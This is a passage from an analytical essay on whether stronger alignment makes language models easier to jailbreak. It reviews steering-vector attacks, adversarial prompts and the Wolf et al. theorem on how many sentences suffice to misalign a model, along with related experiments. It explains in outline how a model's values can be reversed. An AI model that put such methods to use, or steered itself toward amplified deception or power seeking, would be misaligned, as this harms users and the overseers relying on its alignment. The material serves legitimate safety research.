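Stronger alignment could make a model easier to attack even if instruction following plays no part. West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious". They reason that a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad to behave well, and that alignment training sharpens this distinction. Once a model represents the distinction separately from everything else it knows, an adversary may be able to reverse its values while leaving its other abilities intact.

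In March 2023, Cleo Nardo published a less formal version of the idea, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, on the forum LessWrong. Nardo claims that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite from it. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, objects that this shouldn't happen if the property is simple and the training data already contains both it and its opposite.

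The premise that a well-aligned model can recognise bad behaviour is easy to accept. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice test of misaligned behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. This doesn't show that an attacker could make GPT-5.2 behave that way, because a well-behaved model can also answer questions about misaligned AI.

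### Three ways to reverse a model's values

In one of the three kinds of attack that West and Aydin describe, an adversary with access to a model's internal states shifts them by a fixed amount, called a steering vector, that separates bad answers from neutral ones. The refusal direction described earlier can be used this way. West and Aydin expect a more strongly aligned model to have a more accurate steering vector, which would make its alignment easier to reverse.

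The evidence is mixed. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) found that the safer a model was, the more harmful it became when the researchers reversed its alignment without using prompts. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how well steering worked and how far apart the steering vector's two groups of internal states were. It also found that deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, so the danger may be real even if sharper separation doesn't cause it.

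An adversary can also train a second model to rewrite the aligned model's answers to fit opposing values. The aligned model can help produce the training examples, because it readily corrects biased text, and each correction produces a biased and a neutral version of the same text. A better-aligned model is a better source of these examples, but the attack doesn't change that model's own behaviour.

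Only the remaining case, in which the adversary changes the prompt, concerns jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes. West and Aydin argue that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining tendency to misbehave, which is a reason to reduce that tendency to zero. But they think that getting closer to zero also sharpens the model's sense of good and bad and makes such prompts more effective. Their article, an opinion piece published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, contains no experiments on this point. For evidence, they rely on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023).

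### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two parts, each of which assigns probabilities to whole texts:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Here $P_-$ is the badly behaved part, $P_+$ is the well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. The reasoning is that pretraining text comes from many sources, some of which display bad behaviour, and that alignment training makes $\alpha$ small but not necessarily zero.

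A prompt changes the weights. If the prompt is more typical of the bad part, the model continues it more as the bad part would. After a prompt $s$, the odds on the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

These odds can grow faster when the two parts are easier to distinguish, which Wolf and colleagues measure with $\beta$. If the parts are $\beta$-distinguishable and the bad part generates a text one sentence at a time, each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by more than $\beta$ on average. Formally, $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average KL divergence between the two parts' predictions of the next sentence.

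The theorem also needs a score for behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It assumes that $\alpha$ is above zero, that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain $\beta$-distinguishable however long the text gets. It then follows that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small positive $\epsilon$, and that the prompt needs no more than about

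$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad part would write. Their evidence averages more than $\beta$ per sentence, so at least one sequence of $n$ sentences must supply more than $\beta n$ in total, which is enough to outweigh the good part.

Common safeguards mean the adversarial prompt has to be longer, but they don't change the conclusion. If the developer samples many answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. If the developer puts a protective instruction before the user's message, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that instruction.

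### Rarer bad behaviour against more distinctive bad behaviour

Alignment training can affect the formula in two opposite ways. It lengthens the prompt by making $\alpha$ smaller, and it shortens the prompt if it makes $\beta$ larger. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, the numbers work out as follows:

| Weight of the bad part, $\alpha$ | Distinguishability, $\beta$ | Sufficient length (sentences) |
|---|---|---|
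| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 17.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.65 | 10.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 8.8 |

Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds about seven sentences. A 65% increase in $\beta$ cancels the gain, and a larger increase leaves the model with a shorter sufficient prompt than it had before training. In general, training that changes $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ to $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ shortens the prompt when

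$$\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1} > \frac{\log\big(4/(\alpha_2\epsilon)\big)}{\log\big(4/(\alpha_1\epsilon)\big)}$$

Changing $\beta$ has a larger effect than changing $\alpha$ because $\beta$ divides the whole expression, while $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm. To offset a doubling of $\beta$ in the first row, training would have to reduce the bad part's weight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40 million.

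The theorem makes West and Aydin's dilemma precise, but it doesn't show that alignment training increases $\beta$, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Llama 2 13B with and without chat training

Wolf and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat with its base version. They tested two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, from a public collection of test statements. No one can extract the bad part of a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy on statements that show the unwanted behaviour. They then used the stand-in to write prompts, which they fed to the model under test one sentence at a time.

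They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the stand-in's, averaged over ten prompts. If the theory is right, this divergence starts near $\log(1/\alpha)$ and falls by about $\beta$ with each sentence. They also sampled answers after each sentence (32 per prompt for the chat model) and labelled each answer by hand as good or bad, judging only its first sentence.

For both behaviours, the estimated $\beta$ was between 1 and 2 for the base model and about five times larger for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues take this as a hint that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive. They conjecture that such training makes the behaviour easier to bring out with adversarial prompts.

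The base model was already giving bad answers after one sentence. The chat model gave only good answers at that point, and on agreeableness it switched to bad ones after roughly three sentences. These answers don't show that the chat model was easier to misalign, though its decline was more abrupt, as a larger $\beta$ would predict.

A calculation with similar numbers shows how both effects can appear in the same pair of models. For the chat model, take $\log(1/\alpha) = 24$ and $\beta = 8$, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues report and put the turning point at three sentences. For the base model, take $\beta = 1.6$ and assume that the bad part starts with a weight of 5%. The weight of the bad part then grows like this:

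| Sentences in the prompt | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 86 | 50 |
| 4 | 97 | 99.97 |

The chat model is much safer against short prompts and slightly less safe against four-sentence prompts. A typical GCG suffix is 20 tokens, or about one sentence. So even if $\beta$ did rise fivefold, the mathematical model wouldn't predict that alignment training makes short adversarial strings more effective.

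The fivefold difference is uncertain because the prompts for the two models had different formats. The base model's prompts separated sentences with a full stop and a line break, while the chat model's prompts used the markers that its template normally puts around a user's message. Wolf and colleagues chose these markers because prompts in that format misaligned the chat model. In another experiment, they needed the chat model to resist misalignment, so they used plain separators, and it stayed aligned while reading bad sentences.

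The theory doesn't obviously explain that difference, because the sentences expressed the same unwanted behaviour in both formats, but only one format led the model to adopt it. Part of what looks like accumulating evidence may therefore be the model misidentifying the speaker, which is the weakness that the essay-grading suffixes exploited.

The paper has only indirect evidence about model size. In one check, the researchers fine-tuned a good and a bad copy of an earlier LLaMA model and tested whether the two copies' probabilities could be used to distinguish good statements from bad. Accuracy was higher at 30B than at 7B on eight of the ten behaviours they list, and 100% at both sizes on the other two. On statements about acquiring power, it rose from 84% to 99%. If larger models have more distinct good and bad parts, the theory gives a reason why they might be easier to push into bad behaviour.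 However, a classifier that used the models' activations had nearly the same average accuracy over 100 behaviours at 7B (95.2%) and 13B (95.6%). Neither check measured $\beta$ or involved attacking a model.

### From long prompts to short suffixes

The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, but shorter prompts may also work, and GCG shows that they often do. A change in the sufficient length therefore need not change the length of the shortest successful attack, which is what matters for suffixes. With the chat model's values above and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sufficient length is about three and a half sentences, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a 20-token string can succeed.

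The proof also shows that such a prompt exists but gives an attacker no practical way to find it, since real attackers can't draw sentences from a model's bad part. Wolf and colleagues partly addressed this objection with experiments in which prompts drawn from a fine-tuned stand-in for that part worked. But those prompts were readable statements of the unwanted behaviour, whereas GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that they work by dominating the model's attention.

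A gibberish string that is unlikely under both the good and bad parts could still fit the theory if it were much more likely under the bad part, since only the ratio matters. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities that a good and a bad copy of a model assign to successful suffixes, but Wolf and colleagues did not.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the model is a mixture of two parts, one of which stays bad after every possible prompt. Any model's probabilities can be split into two parts, but neither part has to stay bad. For example, a model's output might not depend on its prompt at all, with each sentence independently having a 1% chance of being bad. Bad behaviour is always possible in this model, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because the sentences are independent, so no part of the model stays bad throughout.

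The argument also doesn't fit a model that can drop a character halfway through a text or disregard some of what it reads. Developers can encourage this behavior. For example, Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which works against the assumption that bad text leads to more bad text.

Readers sometimes leave these conditions out. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* calls the paper "solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking cannot be fixed". Wolf and colleagues encourage this reading in their conference slides, which state that a long enough prompt can always misalign a model with frozen parameters. The proof shows this only for models that meet its assumptions.

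The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, so it also doesn't apply if the bad part is removed altogether. West and Aydin would reply that the model becomes easier to flip as $\alpha$ approaches zero. For that to be true of prompts, $\beta$ would have to grow faster than the numerator in the formula, roughly $\log(1/\alpha)$, as training continues. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the sufficient length grows slowly but without limit. Wolf and colleagues compared one base model with one chat model, which is too little to show how $\beta$ and the numerator change during training.

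It would also be hard to confirm that a behaviour has gone. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 24, the bad part has a weight of about 1 in 26 billion, and no ordinary test would sample enough answers to distinguish that from zero. Wolf and colleagues suggest controlling models while they run, for example with steering vectors, because the theorem covers only models whose parameters and internal states are unchanged. West and Aydin list steering vectors among the ways to attack a model.

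### Later tests and theories

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the conjecture about $\beta$. They fitted a formula to the way a model's behaviour changes as its prompt fills with examples. Some terms give the initial probability of each kind of behaviour, much like $\alpha$, and others describe how much the model learns from each example, roughly like $\beta$. When they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that alignment had reduced the initial probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples.

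If that result is typical, alignment training only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. The result conflicts with the fivefold rise in $\beta$ that Wolf and colleagues estimated, but the two studies used different models, behaviours and prompt formats, and neither tested suffixes.

Arora and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 114M parameters, on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the initial probabilities they gave the sources shifted. A large model that gets only as much alignment training as a small one may therefore keep more of its unwanted behaviour. Larger models would then be more exposed when their alignment is weak for their size, whereas Liu and colleagues suggested that strong alignment increases exposure. The result may not apply to real chat models, and Howe and colleagues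 saw the reverse in classifiers trained against attacks.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give the best support for the mixture idea in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave chat models up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how often the models answered yes-or-no questions in character. In their theory, a prompt adds evidence for the persona and a steering vector changes the initial belief in it, so the two effects add in log-odds. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on held-out data. Behaviour changed slowly at first and then flipped, as it did in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

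But each extra example added less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where the evidence from each sentence shrinks as the prompt grows, so the prompt has to be much longer. If total evidence grows with the square root of the number of sentences, the prompt lengths in the earlier example rise from 10.6, 17.5 and 8.8 sentences to roughly 112, 306 and 77. The point at which a larger $\beta$ cancels a smaller $\alpha$ stays the same, but all of these prompts are far longer than a suffix.

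*Mission Impossible* (2024) uses different assumptions to prove another existence theorem, that an attacker can jailbreak a model with high probability unless its possible outputs are concentrated in an extremely safe region. The attacker's chances improve as harmful responses outnumber safe ones. Alignment that concentrates a model's outputs more tightly on safe answers should therefore make it harder to jailbreak, so this theorem doesn't imply a paradox. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns the best that any alignment method can achieve with a given base model and reward, and doesn't address adversarial prompts.

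West and Aydin have since proposed a possible solution with other researchers in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron et al., 2025). They blame the paradox on teaching a model its skills first and its values afterwards. They would rewrite the pretraining data as the experiences of a single narrator with consistent values, so that knowledge and values are harder to separate. If they are right, the paradox comes from how developers currently align models, and more alignment of a different kind could reduce it. The paper includes no experiments, so we don't know whether such a model would resist adversarial suffixes any better.
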